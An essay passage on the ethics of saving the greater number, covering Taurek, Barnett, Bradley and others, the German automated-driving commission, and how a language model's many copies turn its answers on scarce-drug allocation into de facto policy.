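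The requirement that risk should fall "in equal measure" is stronger than the argument needs. In the example of the truck and the cyclist, a program that reduced both groups' deaths by 80% would kill 16 passengers and four cyclists. Another program might kill one passenger and 12 cyclists. It would save seven more lives, and cyclists would still be 40% less likely to die than they are with conventional cars. Taken literally, the requirement rules out the second program because passengers benefit more. But if a program has to be in each person's interests, it is enough that everyone's risk falls, even if some people benefit more than others, as they do with vaccines.

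A cyclist could reply that conventional cars are the wrong comparison. The program that kills 12 cyclists is safer for cyclists than human drivers are, but three times as deadly as the program that kills four. The Commission requires automated cars to do less harm overall than human drivers before the state licenses them. It doesn't specify whether each road user's risk must be lower than with human drivers or lower than with another program the manufacturer could have used.

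The Commission also doesn't think that a justified program makes the resulting deaths acceptable. It regards every killing by an automated vehicle as wrong, and it refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person in an emergency to save several. It compares these deaths to one caused by an airbag that inflates improperly. The death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything that people could reasonably expect to make the airbag safe.

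The airbag comparison doesn't remove the difficulty. An airbag that kills someone has malfunctioned, but a car that steers into one person to avoid five may be doing what its developer intended. The final part of rule 9 helps a little because it forbids those who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who aren't involved. Perhaps a developer may reduce the number of injuries among people already in the car's path, but may not direct the car at someone on the pavement.

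This interpretation fits the question the Commission left open. If several people are already in imminent danger and the only issue is how many innocent people to save, the Commission thought it would "appear reasonable" to demand the option that loses the fewest lives. But its members couldn't agree, and they recommended further study. Taurek's drug shortage is a case of this kind, since all six people will die without help. The rule against offsetting therefore doesn't settle whether a rescue boat should go to the five.

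The Commission also doubted whether programmers should make such decisions at all. It imagined a driver on a hillside road who must either go over the cliff or risk killing children playing ahead. A human driver can choose whether to accept death, but in an automated car a programmer has already made that choice for the driver, without knowing the details of the situation. The Commission therefore warned in Rule 8 that developers can't standardise decisions between one life and another, or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question.

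Yet the Commission adopted a general rule that it knew would sometimes be wrong. Rule 7 requires cars to damage property rather than injure people. The Commission recognised that damage to property could include an oil spill from a tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid, which might hurt many people. It kept the rule because engineers could implement it and it would prevent the most harm in most cases. Basl and Behrends recommend this kind of reasoning, in which the developer chooses a rule for its results across all cases.

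### Why everyone might want the same setting

The appeal to each person's interests had defenders before the Commission reported. Julian Nida-Rümelin spoke to its members about dilemmas, and its report cites an article he wrote with Alexander Hevelke. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller also appealed to people's own interests in arguing for a mandatory setting for every car.

Their argument concerns what happens if owners choose their own cars' settings. In surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, which Nyholm describes, people wanted other people's cars to minimise total harm but their own car always to protect the person inside. Suppose a self-protective setting lowers its owner's annual risk of death by one in a million but raises other people's combined risk by three in a million. Each owner does better by choosing it, whatever everyone else does. But if everyone chooses it, each person's risk falls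 by one in a million because of their own car and rises by three in a million because of other people's.

Everyone would then be safer if the law required the other setting, and each person can see this by considering only their own risk. A numbers sceptic therefore has a reason to support a rule that reduces total deaths. This argument depends on people creating and facing roughly the same risks. Somebody who never travels by car gains nothing from the self-protective setting and has an even stronger reason to want the law. But a person who drives a lot on empty roads might prefer to keep the choice.

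German law has since adopted only part of the Commission's position. The 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving requires vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm, with human life as the highest priority. If danger to human lives is unavoidable, the system must not weigh them by personal characteristics such as age or sex. These provisions contain no explicit rule about whether a car may endanger one person to spare several, and they do not require risk to be distributed equally.

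### One language model, many copies

A developer's choices about a language model can become policy even if nobody has written a rule, because the developer trains one model and runs many identical copies of it. The copies differ only in the text they receive and the random draws that help determine each answer.

Suppose a thousand hospitals each have a drug that can save either one patient or five, and they all ask copies of the same model what to do. The developer never considered this question, but training left the model with a 70% chance of recommending the five and a 30% chance of recommending the one. If the hospitals follow its advice, they will in effect hold a thousand lotteries. Compared with always saving the five, the expected loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 lives per hospital, or 1,200 lives in total, with a standard deviation of about 58.

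Each hospital receives only one answer, so it cannot tell how often the model would give a different one. The developer can estimate this before release by asking the model the same question a thousand times, which would usually give a figure within three percentage points of the true rate. A developer who runs this test and leaves the model unchanged has knowingly accepted a lottery policy.

Without the random draws, every copy would give the same answer to the same question. Either all thousand hospitals would save the five, with no shortfall, or all would save the one, with a shortfall of 4,000. If the developer releases such a model without checking its answer, the uncertainty is like that of the hospital network that tossed a single coin to settle all its cases. A patient's survival might also depend on how a member of staff phrased the question, if the model tended to favour whichever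 group was mentioned first.

Copies of an AI model often can't distinguish between the people who write to them, so even an answer to one person can work like a policy. In a hypothetical case, a million people ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. Answering them all prevents 1,000 accidental poisonings but helps people commit ten deliberate ones. Refusing them all avoids helping with those ten but leaves the 1,000 accidents to happen. Answering half the time at random prevents only 500 accidents and still helps with five deliberate poisonings. If everyone is equally exposed to both dangers, each person is safer when the model always answers.

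A copy of an AI model could reason similarly about its own answer. Other copies will probably respond to the same text in the same way, so it could look for the response that would be best if all of them gave it. But its answer doesn't cause theirs, and decision theorists disagree about whether this kind of correlation gives an agent a reason to act.

Even if it does, a copy that adopts the counting policy on the day is more like the doctor with six patients already on the ward and no rule to follow than like the developer, who could have chosen the policy before any of a hospital's patients fell ill.

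## What changes when the people at risk are known

A hospital adopts the counting policy in January, when every patient is equally likely to be any of the six people in a future shortage. In June, it has one supply of the drug, which can save either five patients or Maria alone. The policy gave Maria a 5/6 chance of surviving such a shortage in January, but now it gives her none. The hospital justified the policy by each patient's chances, so Maria can ask what justifies it to her now.

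Since January, one patient has come to need the whole supply, and the doctors have learned who she is. These changes can happen at different times. If the shortage begins overnight and nobody reads the patients' notes until morning, Maria already needs the whole supply before any doctor knows it. A numbers sceptic who accepted the policy in January but wants to toss a coin in June has to say which change justifies the coin toss.

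### Six choices about one die

Zach Barnett argues in *Save the Five* that even someone like Taurek should save the larger group if the rescuer doesn't know who is in it. His main premise is that a rescuer who can improve one person's chance of survival without affecting anyone else should do so.

The argument starts with one person, Alex, who is in danger. Somebody rolled a die yesterday, and nobody knows the result. The rescuer must press one of two buttons. The first saves Alex only if the die came up 1, and the second saves him only if it came up any other number. The second button might still doom him, but the rescuer should clearly press it because it gives him a 5/6 chance of survival instead of 1/6.

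The same reasoning extends to the six people, numbered 1 to 6, whom a die roll has divided between two islands. The person whose number came up is alone on the small island, and the other five are on the other island. For each person in turn, the rescuer chooses between two instructions. One saves that person only if their number came up, a 1/6 chance, and the other saves them only if it didn't, a 5/6 chance.

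Each of these choices is just like the choice about Alex, and none of them affects the other five people. The rescuer should therefore pick the 5/6 chance every time. If the die came up 4, person 4 will die and everyone else will live. Whatever the die showed, the six choices together have exactly the same result as sending the ship to the bigger island.

Barnett draws on Caspar Hare's more general version of this reasoning. In *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016), Hare argues that it is fine to act in a person's expected interests when dealing with that person alone, and that many such dealings can add up to dealing with a group. Hare concludes that we should do what is best in expectation for everybody, even where some moral theories forbid it.

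Barnett also presents the case as a single choice, since a sceptic could object that a series of choices may differ morally from a single choice with the same result. The rescuer must submit one plan that gives each of the six people one of the two instructions, so there are 2⁶, or 64, possible plans.

Suppose a plan gives *k* people the 1/6 chance. With probability *k*/6, the die picks one of them. That person and everyone with the better chance live, and the other *k* − 1 people die, leaving 7 − *k* survivors. Otherwise, the die picks someone with the better chance. That person and all *k* people with the worse chance die, leaving 5 − *k* survivors.

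| People given the worse chance | Number of plans | Survivors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ship to the bigger island) | 1 | 5 for certain | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 (probability 1/6) or 4 (5/6) | 4.33 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 (1/3) or 3 (2/3) | 3.67 |
| 3 | 20 | 4 (1/2) or 2 (1/2) | 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 (2/3) or 1 (1/3) | 2.33 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 (5/6) or 0 (1/6) | 1.67 |
| 6 (ship to the small island) | 1 | 1 for certain | 1 |

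For example, one plan gives person 1 the worse chance and everyone else the better one. If the die comes up 1, all six people live, because person 1's number came up and nobody else's did. If it comes up 4, persons 1 and 4 die. The plan therefore saves six people with probability 1/6 and four people otherwise.

Whenever a plan gives someone the worse chance, another plan raises that person's chance from 1/6 to 5/6 and changes nothing for the other five. The premise therefore rules out 63 of the plans and leaves only the one that sends the ship to the bigger island. This argument doesn't use the averages in the table, and it doesn't weigh one person's gain against another's loss, since no one's chance gets worse.

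The argument also counts against tossing a coin between the islands, since that would lower everyone's chance to 1/2.

### Refusing to count even here

A sceptic could deny that the rescuer has to press the better button for Alex. Barnett admits that this would end the debate, but thinks the position is very radical. If the rescuer needn't raise Alex's chance from 1/6 to 5/6, they presumably needn't raise it from 1% to 99% either, which leaves little of the duty to rescue. Taurek's view was supposed to be radical about conflicts between people, and Alex's case doesn't involve a conflict.

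Another option is to choose a plan that might save all six people. Some contractualists, including Sophia Reibetanz, judge people's complaints ex post, meaning by how things turn out. Sending the ship to the bigger island is certain to leave one person with a complaint about being left to die, while giving person 1 the worse chance has a 1/6 probability of saving everyone, so that nobody has such a complaint.

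But that plan doesn't improve anyone's chance of survival. Persons 2 to 6 have a 5/6 chance either way, and person 1's chance falls to 1/6 only to change how the six people's fates are linked. Five times out of six, two people die instead of one. Choosing at random who gets the worse chance wouldn't help, because everyone's overall chance would then be 26/36, or about 72%, compared with 83% if the ship goes to the bigger island.

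A sceptic might instead agree that the rescuer must save the five when all 64 plans are available, but not when the only choice is between the two islands. This violates a consistency condition that the economist Amartya Sen described. If an option is required, it should still be required after some of the alternatives disappear. It would be strange if adding 62 plans that the rescuer had no interest in choosing created a duty to save the five.

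Hare's own discussion of similar cases offers a principled defence of this position, though. A review of his book *The Limits of Kindness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a rescuer who can row left to save one person in three hours or right to save another in two and a half, but doesn't know who is where. According to *Prospectism*, the rescuer should row right, because each person is equally likely to be on either side and would be better off with a quicker rescue. According to *Deferentialism*, the rescuer may defer to the judgement they would make if they knew all the facts. If they would have no preference between saving Andy in three hours and saving Ben in two and a half, or the other way round, they needn't have one now.

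A numbers sceptic can apply Deferentialism to the two islands. If the sceptic knew that person 4 was alone, they would have no preference between the islands, and the same is true for every other result of the die. They can therefore have no preference before learning the result.

This doesn't mean neglecting Alex. A rescuer who knew how the die had landed would strongly prefer one of Alex's buttons, but which one depends on the result. Deferring to that better-informed judgement therefore doesn't settle what to do, so it makes sense to go by the probabilities. The same is true of each step that improves one person's chance in the 64 plans. A sceptic could therefore approve of all six improvements and still have no preference between the first plan and the last.

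A commenter on Barnett's 2021 blog post, also called *Save the Five*, gave a similar defence. The commenter thought uncertainty matters when rescuers don't know which of their options are permissible. Rescuers in Alex's case don't know this, but a sceptic choosing between the islands already knows that both options are permissible.

Hare favours Prospectism, because better prospects for everyone are a reason to take the shorter route and there is no reason to take the longer one. But according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book calls the choice between the two principles "a difficult, open problem". The reviewer also suggests a simple objection, that Prospectism treats a choice that determines which of two people gets rescued like a choice about how quickly to rescue one person, when these seem morally different.

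Deferentialism is the best of these replies, but it is hard to defend to the people in danger. If they know as little as the rescuer, all six would ask for the ship to go to the bigger island. The sceptic can answer only that someone would object if they knew where they were, but cannot say which of the six.

### The Joker's lost form

Bradley had already argued against equal-chance lotteries using a case in which nobody knows which group they will be in. The Joker has captured Alice, Bob and Carol, and will divide them at random into a group of two and a group of one. At noon, Batman must fill in a form saying whether to spare the larger or the smaller group. If he chooses the larger group, each hostage has a 2/3 chance of survival. A coin toss would give each a 1/2 chance, and Timmermann's wheel of fortune would give each 5/9. Batman believes in giving everyone the greatest equal chance,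 so he chooses the larger group.

The Joker then divides the hostages, and Carol is alone. At one o'clock the Joker realises he has lost the form, and Batman must fill in another. Now that the groups exist, Batman's principle seems to require a coin toss. Bradley thinks no plausible principle could require different answers at noon and at one o'clock, since Batman knew at noon that the groups might turn out this way. If Batman had also known that the Joker often loses forms, it would have been crazy to plan on giving a different answer the second time. Bradley concludes that Batman should save the larger group both times, and that rescuers in general should save the greater number.

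Timmermann might reply that the hostages would accept a lower chance of survival at noon so that nobody would later dismiss their claim outright. Bradley answers that hostages want a later chance only because they want to survive, so it makes no sense for them to lower their chance of surviving to get one.

One could also reply that Carol had a fair chance at noon, so Batman doesn't owe her a second one. Bradley asks us to imagine that random currents carried the people in the usual island case there by canoe. If an earlier chance were enough, the rescuer would have to save the larger group in this case, but toss a coin if the currents had been certain to carry everyone where they went. It is hard to see why the currents should matter so much. If they did, a hospital might have to find out whether Maria's illness was a matter of chance before deciding whether to toss a coin for her.

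### Two kinds of probability

Almeida (2010), in *Chance, Epistemic Probability and Saving Lives*, thinks Batman should change his answer because Carol's chance has changed. Almeida distinguishes *objective chance*, which depends on how things stand in the world at a given time, from *epistemic probability*, which depends on what someone knows. If Batman hasn't seen the groups at one o'clock and chooses the larger one, Carol's epistemic probability of survival is still 2/3, but her objective chance is zero.

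According to Almeida, the principle of equal chances is about objective chance, so Batman should toss a coin even if he doesn't know which of the three hostages is alone. He could call that person "C", and he would then know that choosing the larger group gives C no chance of being saved. Since all three have equally strong claims, Almeida thinks Batman doesn't need to know anything else about C.

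Almeida also points out that if epistemic probability were what mattered, Batman ought to refuse an offer to see the groups, because looking would reduce the greatest equal probability he could give the hostages from 2/3 to 1/2. But refusing to look wouldn't make anyone objectively more likely to survive.

Almeida compares this with a case in which Alice and Bob have each probably gone to one place, but neither is there. In that case, Batman should check before he sends help, because checking prevents him from sending it to an empty place. But when he has to choose between Carol and the other two, seeing who is in each group doesn't let him save anyone he couldn't have saved before.

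Alex's case is a bigger problem for Almeida's view. The die has already landed, so each button gives Alex an objective chance of either zero or one. A rescuer who doesn't know which button would save Alex can't follow the advice to give Alex the greatest objective chance, and has to rely on epistemic probability. If epistemic probability matters when one person is in danger, Almeida has to explain why it stops mattering when three people are.

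Barnett's blog version of *Save the Five* raises a related problem about timing. Suppose somebody rolls the die at midnight and nobody sees the result until morning. On a view like Almeida's, a rescuer who decides at 11:59 p.m. should save the five, but one who decides at 12:01 a.m. should toss a coin, even though both know equally little about who will be alone. Bradley adds that if everything is determined in advance, all objective chances are zero or one. Even a coin toss would then not give Carol a 1/2 chance in Almeida's sense.

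### Keeping an earlier commitment

Lang and Lawlor (2013), in *In Defense of Batman*, assume that at one o'clock Batman knows who is in each group. In one of the two defenses of equal chances they consider, Batman changes his answer because showing Carol equal respect requires something different once she is alone. They think it would be reasonable for him to choose the larger group if he had to fill in the form only at noon, and to toss a coin if he had to fill it in only at one. If he had to fill it in at both times, they don't think it would be absurd for him to do both.

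For Bradley's own story, though, they prefer a defence based on what Batman has already done. Suppose the Joker has only two hostages, Alice and Bob. Batman tosses a coin at noon, it favours Bob, and the Joker then loses the form. The first toss took Bob out of danger, and tossing again would put him back in it. Similarly, when Batman chose the larger group at noon, he took whoever would be in that group out of danger. At one o'clock he should stick to that decision because of his earlier commitment, not because two people outnumber one.

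Lang and Lawlor contrast this with a case in which the Joker tears up the noon form and reveals that he had already divided the hostages. Batman's choice at noon didn't remove anyone from danger, so he has no commitment to keep and should toss a coin.

Lang and Lawlor think this explanation also avoids an uncomfortable result. In one of Bradley's variations, all three hostages have sore throats. The Joker will put two of them at random on the left and right and kill one of those two. The third will live, and the Joker will also cure the third hostage's throat if Batman spares the person on the right. At noon, each hostage has a 2/3 chance of survival whichever side Batman spares, but sparing the person on the right also gives each a 1/3 chance of a cure, so everyone has a slight reason to prefer it. Bradley thinks Batman shouldn't change his mind if the Joker loses the form, and accepts that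 a sore throat can therefore decide who lives. Lang and Lawlor can agree that Batman should stick to his decision without accepting that a sore throat should decide who lives when there is no earlier decision.

Their explanation suits a hospital with a standing policy. In January, the hospital committed its drug to whichever group would be larger, and it can keep that commitment in June even though it now knows Maria is alone. The coastguard captain could give the same reason for sailing north. But a commitment only explains why the hospital should keep its policy. If it had chosen the lottery policy in January, it would have the same reason to toss a coin in June. The case for choosing the counting policy therefore still has to come from people's earlier chances.

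A commitment doesn't help the sceptic answer Barnett, because Barnett's rescuer makes only one decision. Nobody has already filled in a form or removed anyone from danger.

### A name, a face or a life story

A numbers sceptic could accept everything Barnett concludes about the die and still toss a coin for Maria. On this view, which Barnett calls the soft line, the rescuer must save the five as long as there is no way to learn who is alone, but no longer has that duty after learning who would die. Barnett asks what exactly the rescuer has to learn for the duty to end.

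If the rescuer decides to call whoever is on the small island "Sam", the rescuer knows that Sam is alone, but only by having made up a name. Suppose instead that the rescuer assigns the letters A to F to the six people in alphabetical order of surname, and learns that person B is on the small island. The rescuer has now discovered something, but it seems far too trivial to cancel a duty to save five people. Learning the person's full name or social security number seems almost as trivial.

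People's chances depend on how the rescuer describes them. If the ship goes to the bigger island, each person has a 5/6 chance of rescue when described as "person 1", "person 2" and so on, but the person the rescuer calls "Sam" has none. The rescuer knew this from the start, and Almeida thinks that is already enough to require a coin toss. Someone who takes the soft line has to explain why a made-up name isn't enough but some better description is.

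In the comments on the blog version of *Save the Five*, Barnett admits that imagining the face of the person who will die makes Taurek's view more appealing. But Barnett distrusts this reaction, because a person's appearance shouldn't affect whether a rescuer has to save them.

Barnett also assumes that what matters is what the rescuer knows, not what the six people know. This is plausible when we judge the rescuer. A doctor who gives chemotherapy to a patient with no sign of cancer acts wrongly, even if the patient turns out to have it. But the islanders' agreement to the captain's policy depended on what they knew. If the person on the small island already knows where they are, they have no self-interested reason to agree to save the five. A rescuer who doesn't know where that person is can still honestly tell them, "I did what seemed most likely to save you", but can't add that the person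 would have chosen the same thing.

### Knowing someone well

Barnett finds the most promising answer for the soft line in Hare's work on how much a rescuer knows about the people affected. Names and numbers may be irrelevant, but it might matter if the rescuer knows "normatively rich" details, Barnett's term for details that bear on what is valuable in a person's life. Hare argues that such knowledge can make a moral difference in various situations, though Barnett notes that Hare doesn't specifically apply this to Taurek's case.

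A commenter on the blog version of *Save the Five* used a choice between two jobs to explain why details could matter. If we know nothing else about the jobs, we should prefer whichever pays $5 a week more. But if we learn that one is a rewarding career in the arts and the other a lucrative career in business, we might reasonably have no preference, and an extra $5 a week might not change that. Another participant suggested that human lives could be similar. If we know only that all six are people, saving five is better than saving one, but once we know about their work, their families and what they care about, the five might no longer clearly outweigh the one.

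Barnett tested this suggestion with a variation. Suppose the rescuer knows the five people on the bigger island well, and also knows Ann and Beth well. Either Ann or Beth is alone on the small island, but the rescuer doesn't know which. The participant who suggested the view thought it should probably require saving the five, but admitted that this seemed ad hoc. The rescuer knows just as much about the lives at stake as someone who has learned that Ann is the one on the small island. If Ann and Beth lead very similar lives, it is even harder to see why the rescuer would need to know which of them is there.

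Barnett argues that even if rich knowledge does make a difference, Taurek's view then applies to very few cases. The rescuer has to know all six people well without having a special concern for any of them, since many people who count numbers already allow a rescuer to save a close friend instead of five strangers. On this version, a rescuer should still save the larger group when everyone is a stranger, and so should a charity that helps distant people it has never met. Taurek presented his view as one about strangers, so this version no longer covers the case he started with.

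This also differs from prioritizing identified victims over statistical ones, because the rescuer in these cases may know both groups equally well.

Henning, in *Numbers without aggregation*, offers a reason to save the larger group that doesn't depend on how much the rescuer knows. Henning thinks rescuers should do what the people in danger would decide if each had an equal vote. If everyone votes to save themselves, the five win five to one, even if the rescuer has known all six for years. Henning argues that this respects everyone's equal right to decide without adding up their losses, and that majority rule is better than a lottery. Barnett finds it plausible that rescuers should respect people's preferences this way, but points out that Taurek isn't committed to it. A sceptic could accept that everyone has an equal say and still think a lottery respects that better than a vote the lone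 person is certain to lose.

### Systems that know little and systems that know a lot

A rescue dispatch program could identify the people at risk only by record number. Suppose one table lists how many people are at each site, and another lists the record numbers for each site. The program chooses a site from the first table, then looks up the record numbers. If an engineer reverses those steps, the program will already have data showing that record 4417 is alone at a site before it chooses.

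It is hard to believe that the order of two database queries could decide whether the program must save the five or hold a lottery, but it would if learning a record number cancelled the duty to save them. Names and photographs would help the program tell the six people apart, but would give it little information about what any of them would lose by dying. Someone who takes the soft line and thinks only rich knowledge matters should therefore agree that this program must save the five. On Almeida's view, it should hold a lottery whichever query it runs first, because somebody is already alone.

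Suppose the six patients have all talked to the same AI model for years about their work, families and plans, and their hospital asks the model who should get the drug. If knowing the patients well matters, the model may be free to recommend saving the one. A program that has only admission numbers at the next hospital must recommend saving the five, even though both hospitals have the same amount of the drug and patients with the same needs.

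It isn't clear that having someone's stored conversations counts as knowing them well. If the model has access to all six patients' conversations but hasn't opened them, it could change its own duty by opening a few files. If knowing someone well requires appreciating what is valuable in their life, a model that can retrieve every detail might not qualify. One commenter on the blog version of *Save the Five* suggested that some kind of acquaintance, even eye contact, might make the difference, a condition most software would not meet.

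A developer can avoid much of this problem by deciding in advance whether the model may open these files when it allocates scarce treatment. Suppose the model would save the five if the files stayed closed, but toss a coin if it opened them. The developer's decision about the files would then be a choice between the counting policy, which keeps them closed, and the lottery policy. Patients who don't know where they will be in a shortage have the same reason as the islanders to prefer the counting policy, even if they think a rescuer who knew them well would owe them a coin toss.

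Almeida is right that once the groups exist, refusing to look at them doesn't raise anyone's objective chance. But the developer decides before the groups exist, when a policy of not opening the files can still raise every patient's chance.

Opening the files would also raise a fairness problem, because the model will have more information about some patients than others. It might have years of conversations with the lone patient but only admission forms for the five. A participant in the discussion of *Save the Five* thought that learning about Ann's projects and her dedication as a mother could make it permissible to save her instead of two other people, even if their lives were just as rich. If the same applied here, five patients could lose their claim to the drug because the sixth had used the model more. Barnett's version of the view avoids this by requiring rich knowledge of all six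 people, but then the duty to save the five would return if even one of the six had never used the model.

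## People who are always in the smaller group

Because the islanders didn't know where they would be during an eruption, the coastguard captain could justify to them the decision to save the larger group. Taurek then changes the example so that most people live around the north end of the island and a few live in the south. Someone proposes that they all pay equally for an evacuation ship that will go to the larger group whenever it can't reach everyone.

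The southerners can see that the same payment buys them less protection than it buys the northerners. They might still pay, since a ship could rescue them when the volcano threatened only the south. Taurek accepts that joining on these terms may be their best option, but he denies that they would think the policy gave everyone's interests equal weight.

He thinks that if the southerners had enough bargaining power, they might hold out for equal chances of rescue, lower payments or some benefit from elsewhere. He dismisses northerners who respond by appealing to morality and asking the southerners to agree that it would be better for the larger number to survive, and says it would be "less hypocritical" simply to force the policy on the minority.

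Taurek compares the counting policy with one that rescues medical researchers, managers and people with IQs over 120 first. He thinks that if the north already had more people than the ship could hold, convincing the southerners that the counting policy shows equal concern for their survival would be as hard as convincing workers with IQs under 100 that the other policy shows equal concern for theirs.

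His standard is demanding because the policy must give each person the best chance of rescue consistent with everyone else getting an equal chance. If someone has a 60% chance of being in the larger group and their neighbours have a 90% chance, counting gives that person a better chance of rescue than a coin toss would, but they can still complain that their neighbours get a better one. People who are always in the smaller group can make the same complaint, and can also complain that counting gives them a worse chance than a coin toss would.

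### A 30% chance of being in the larger group

Suppose every emergency on the island endangers two southerners and three northerners, with three people in one place and two in another. People move around, so the groups are often mixed. A southerner has a 30% chance of being in the group of three, and a northerner has an 80% chance.

Under the counting policy, those are also their chances of rescue. If the captain instead saves the smaller group 20% of the time, a southerner has a 24% chance of being rescued in the larger group (0.3 × 0.8) and a 14% chance of being rescued in the smaller one (0.7 × 0.2), or 38% in total. The same calculation for a northerner gives 68%.

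| Chance that the smaller group wins | Southerner's chance of rescue | Northerner's chance of rescue | Average survivors out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (counting policy) | 30% | 80% | 3.0 |
| 20% | 38% | 68% | 2.8 |
| 50% (coin toss) | 50% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 100% (always save the smaller group) | 70% | 20% | 2.0 |

Each percentage point added to the smaller group's chance of winning raises a southerner's chance of rescue by 0.4 points. Any rule that favours the larger group, even slightly, therefore gives the southerner less than the 50% chance a coin toss would give, so the southerner prefers the coin toss.

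But a southerner who cared only about surviving would prefer always saving the smaller group to tossing a coin. To defend the coin toss, the southerner needs a reason that northerners could also accept, such as the contractualist argument for making the lowest chance as high as possible. The coin gives everyone a 50% chance, and every other rule in the table gives someone a lower one.

Pairwise comparison, which minimises the largest individual loss, by contrast favours counting. Switching from the coin to counting lowers each southerner's chance by 20 percentage points, while switching back would lower each northerner's by 30. This comparison doesn't depend on the fact that there are more northerners. The method produced a tie when everyone knew their group for certain, but it doesn't here because northerners' chances under counting are further from one half than southerners' are.

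If southerners had only a 10% chance of being in the larger group and northerners had 70%, the same method would favour the coin, however many northerners there were. Compared with the coin, counting would lower each southerner's chance of rescue by 40 percentage points and raise each northerner's by only 20. So an anti-aggregative view can support counting in the case of one standing minority and lotteries in the case of another, depending on how often its members are outnumbered.

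On the original figures, over a thousand emergencies, the counting policy saves 900 more northerners and 400 fewer southerners than coin tosses would. An aggregationist can justify this to the southerners by pointing to the 500 extra survivors, but a numbers sceptic who wants to keep the counting policy needs a different justification.

### Choosing as if nobody knew

One could ask what the southerners would choose if they didn't know they were southerners. If they followed Harsanyi and assumed they were equally likely to be any of the five people, counting would give them a 60% chance of rescue, and a coin flip would give them 50%.

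But no islander has a 60% chance. That figure is the average of the two southerners' 30% and the three northerners' 80%, and it is higher than 50% because the northerners' total gains exceed the southerners' total losses. Averaging adds up people's chances before the emergency instead of lives after it. The airline traveller could treat other passengers' deaths as evidence of a shared risk, but a southerner would be wrong to treat the northerners' good prospects as evidence about their own.

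A follower of Harsanyi can answer that the imagined ignorance is meant to make the southerner impartial, not to estimate a real risk. That is a reasonable purpose, but it doesn't answer the sceptic's objection that an impartial person doesn't have to add up gains and losses in this way.

Rawls argued that the people in his original position should guard against ending up in the worst position rather than assume that they had an equal chance of being anyone. If the positions are those of a southerner and a northerner, each with a certain chance of rescue, they would choose the coin, because it raises the worst chance from 30% to 50%. Rawls's version avoids aggregation here, but it no longer supports counting.

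Appealing to what people would choose if they didn't know their place may also justify too much. A note in *Each Counts for One* (Muñoz 2024) cites Frances Kamm's argument that this kind of reasoning conflicts with principles many of Taurek's critics accept, such as the doctrine of double effect. That doctrine holds that harming people as a means is harder to justify than harming them as a side effect. People who didn't know their place might, for example, improve their chances by letting surgeons kill one patient to provide organs for five.

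Munoz-Dardé (2005), in *The Distribution of Numbers and the Comprehensiveness of Reasons*, grants that always saving the greater number gives someone in strict ignorance the best chance of survival. Munoz-Dardé sees no obvious connection between this and Anscombe's question of who is wronged if the rescuer saves the few. Anscombe thought that a doctor who gives the drug to one patient who needs it, rather than to five others, hasn't wasted it, so none of the five can say that the doctor owed it to them.

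### Compensating the southerners

Taurek's own suggestions can work even when people know where they live. Suppose two fifths of the islanders are southerners, and splitting the cost of the ship equally would mean $100 each. If people instead paid in proportion to their chance of rescue under the counting policy, a southerner would pay $50 and a northerner about $133. But a southerner might well refuse to accept a 20-percentage-point lower chance of survival to save $50.

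The southerners' added risk is easier to compare with their compensation if the northerners compensate them with safety. Suppose each islander has a 1 in 100 chance of being in an emergency each year. A southerner's annual risk of death is 0.5% with coin tosses and 0.7% with counting. If the northerners buy a warning system that cuts southerners' emergencies by 30%, a southerner's risk under counting falls to 0.49%. A northerner's risk is 0.2% under counting and 0.5% under coin tosses.

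Everyone is now safer than they would be with the coin and no warning system, and each can accept the arrangement for that reason alone. Nobody has added up anything across people. A southerner would be safer still with the warning system and the coin, but the northerners would have no reason to pay for that. (The risks do not fall equally, so the arrangement would fail the German ethics commission's condition for programming cars, read literally.)

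Compensating the south as a whole would bring back aggregation. A new school might be worth more to the southerners in total than the safety they give up, but it would do little for a southerner without children. The northerners have to compensate each southerner individually, and they have to do it before the eruption, because nobody can compensate a southerner after the ship has gone north.

Bargaining power matters too. Southerners too poor to buy their own ship might accept counting for almost nothing, since they would otherwise have no ship. Their agreement would show that the deal was better than having no ship, which is a low standard of fairness.

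### A guaranteed minimum chance

The islanders might instead guarantee the smaller group a 20% chance of rescue in every emergency. This raises a southerner's chance from 30% to 38%, but on average one more person dies in every five emergencies.

If the islanders choose 20% by weighing southerners' chances against the number of lives lost, they are aggregating. But they could also choose it by trying to limit how far each person's chance falls below what it would be under the rule that suits them best. Among rules between counting and the coin toss, a southerner's best chance is 50% and a northerner's is 80%. With a 20% guarantee, each falls 12 points short. A higher guarantee would increase the northerners' shortfall, and a lower one would increase the southerners'.

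This calculation uses no totals, so it gives the same answer however many northerners there are. But the answer depends on which rules people consider. If those rules include always saving the smaller group, a southerner's best chance rises to 70%, and the guarantee that balances the two shortfalls doubles to 40%. A sceptic can therefore set a minimum without aggregation, but has to explain why people should consider some rules and not others.

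There may also be a limit on what a minority can demand. Munoz-Dardé imagines a disease that kills one person in a hundred million in their mid-teens. A cure would take all the money that now goes to education, the arts and the humanities. Most people hesitate to spend so much on one teenager, even to prevent an early death. Munoz-Dardé thinks any one person can reasonably claim only a limited share of common resources, even to stay alive. A consequentialist would instead say that other people's combined needs outweigh the teenager's.

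On this view, a southerner might have a claim to a share in the ship, but not to a second ship that would use up the island's whole budget. Munoz-Dardé insists that no algorithm determines where the limit lies. The islanders would therefore have to use their judgement to choose between 20% and 30%.

### Taking many public decisions together

In a footnote, Taurek considers whether the southerners' losses might even out. The ship could be one of many things the islanders buy through their government. The southerners may have gained at the northerners' expense in the past, and may expect to again. Perhaps everyone benefits in the long run. Taurek despairs of finding "a clear line of argument in this mare's nest" and leaves the issue to theories of government.

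Such an argument would need other situations to offset the southerners' disadvantage. Suppose the island's hospital also runs short of drugs, and the odds there are reversed. Southerners have an 80% chance of being in the larger group and northerners have 30%, perhaps because southerners' illnesses usually need smaller doses. For anyone who is equally likely to face an eruption or a drug shortage, saving the larger group in both situations gives a 55% chance of survival, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Each islander combines only their own chances, so this doesn't aggregate across people.

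The calculation assumes that nobody faces both emergencies. A southerner who did would have a 24% chance of surviving both under counting (0.3 × 0.8) and a 25% chance with coin tosses.

In practice, the odds may not be reversed. People in remote places may be in the smaller group for ambulances, flood defences and specialist clinics for the same reason. Considering more policies together makes their complaint stronger. To show that losses even out, a government would have to track individuals across its services, because a regional total could hide people who lose in all of them.

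### Letting everyone vote

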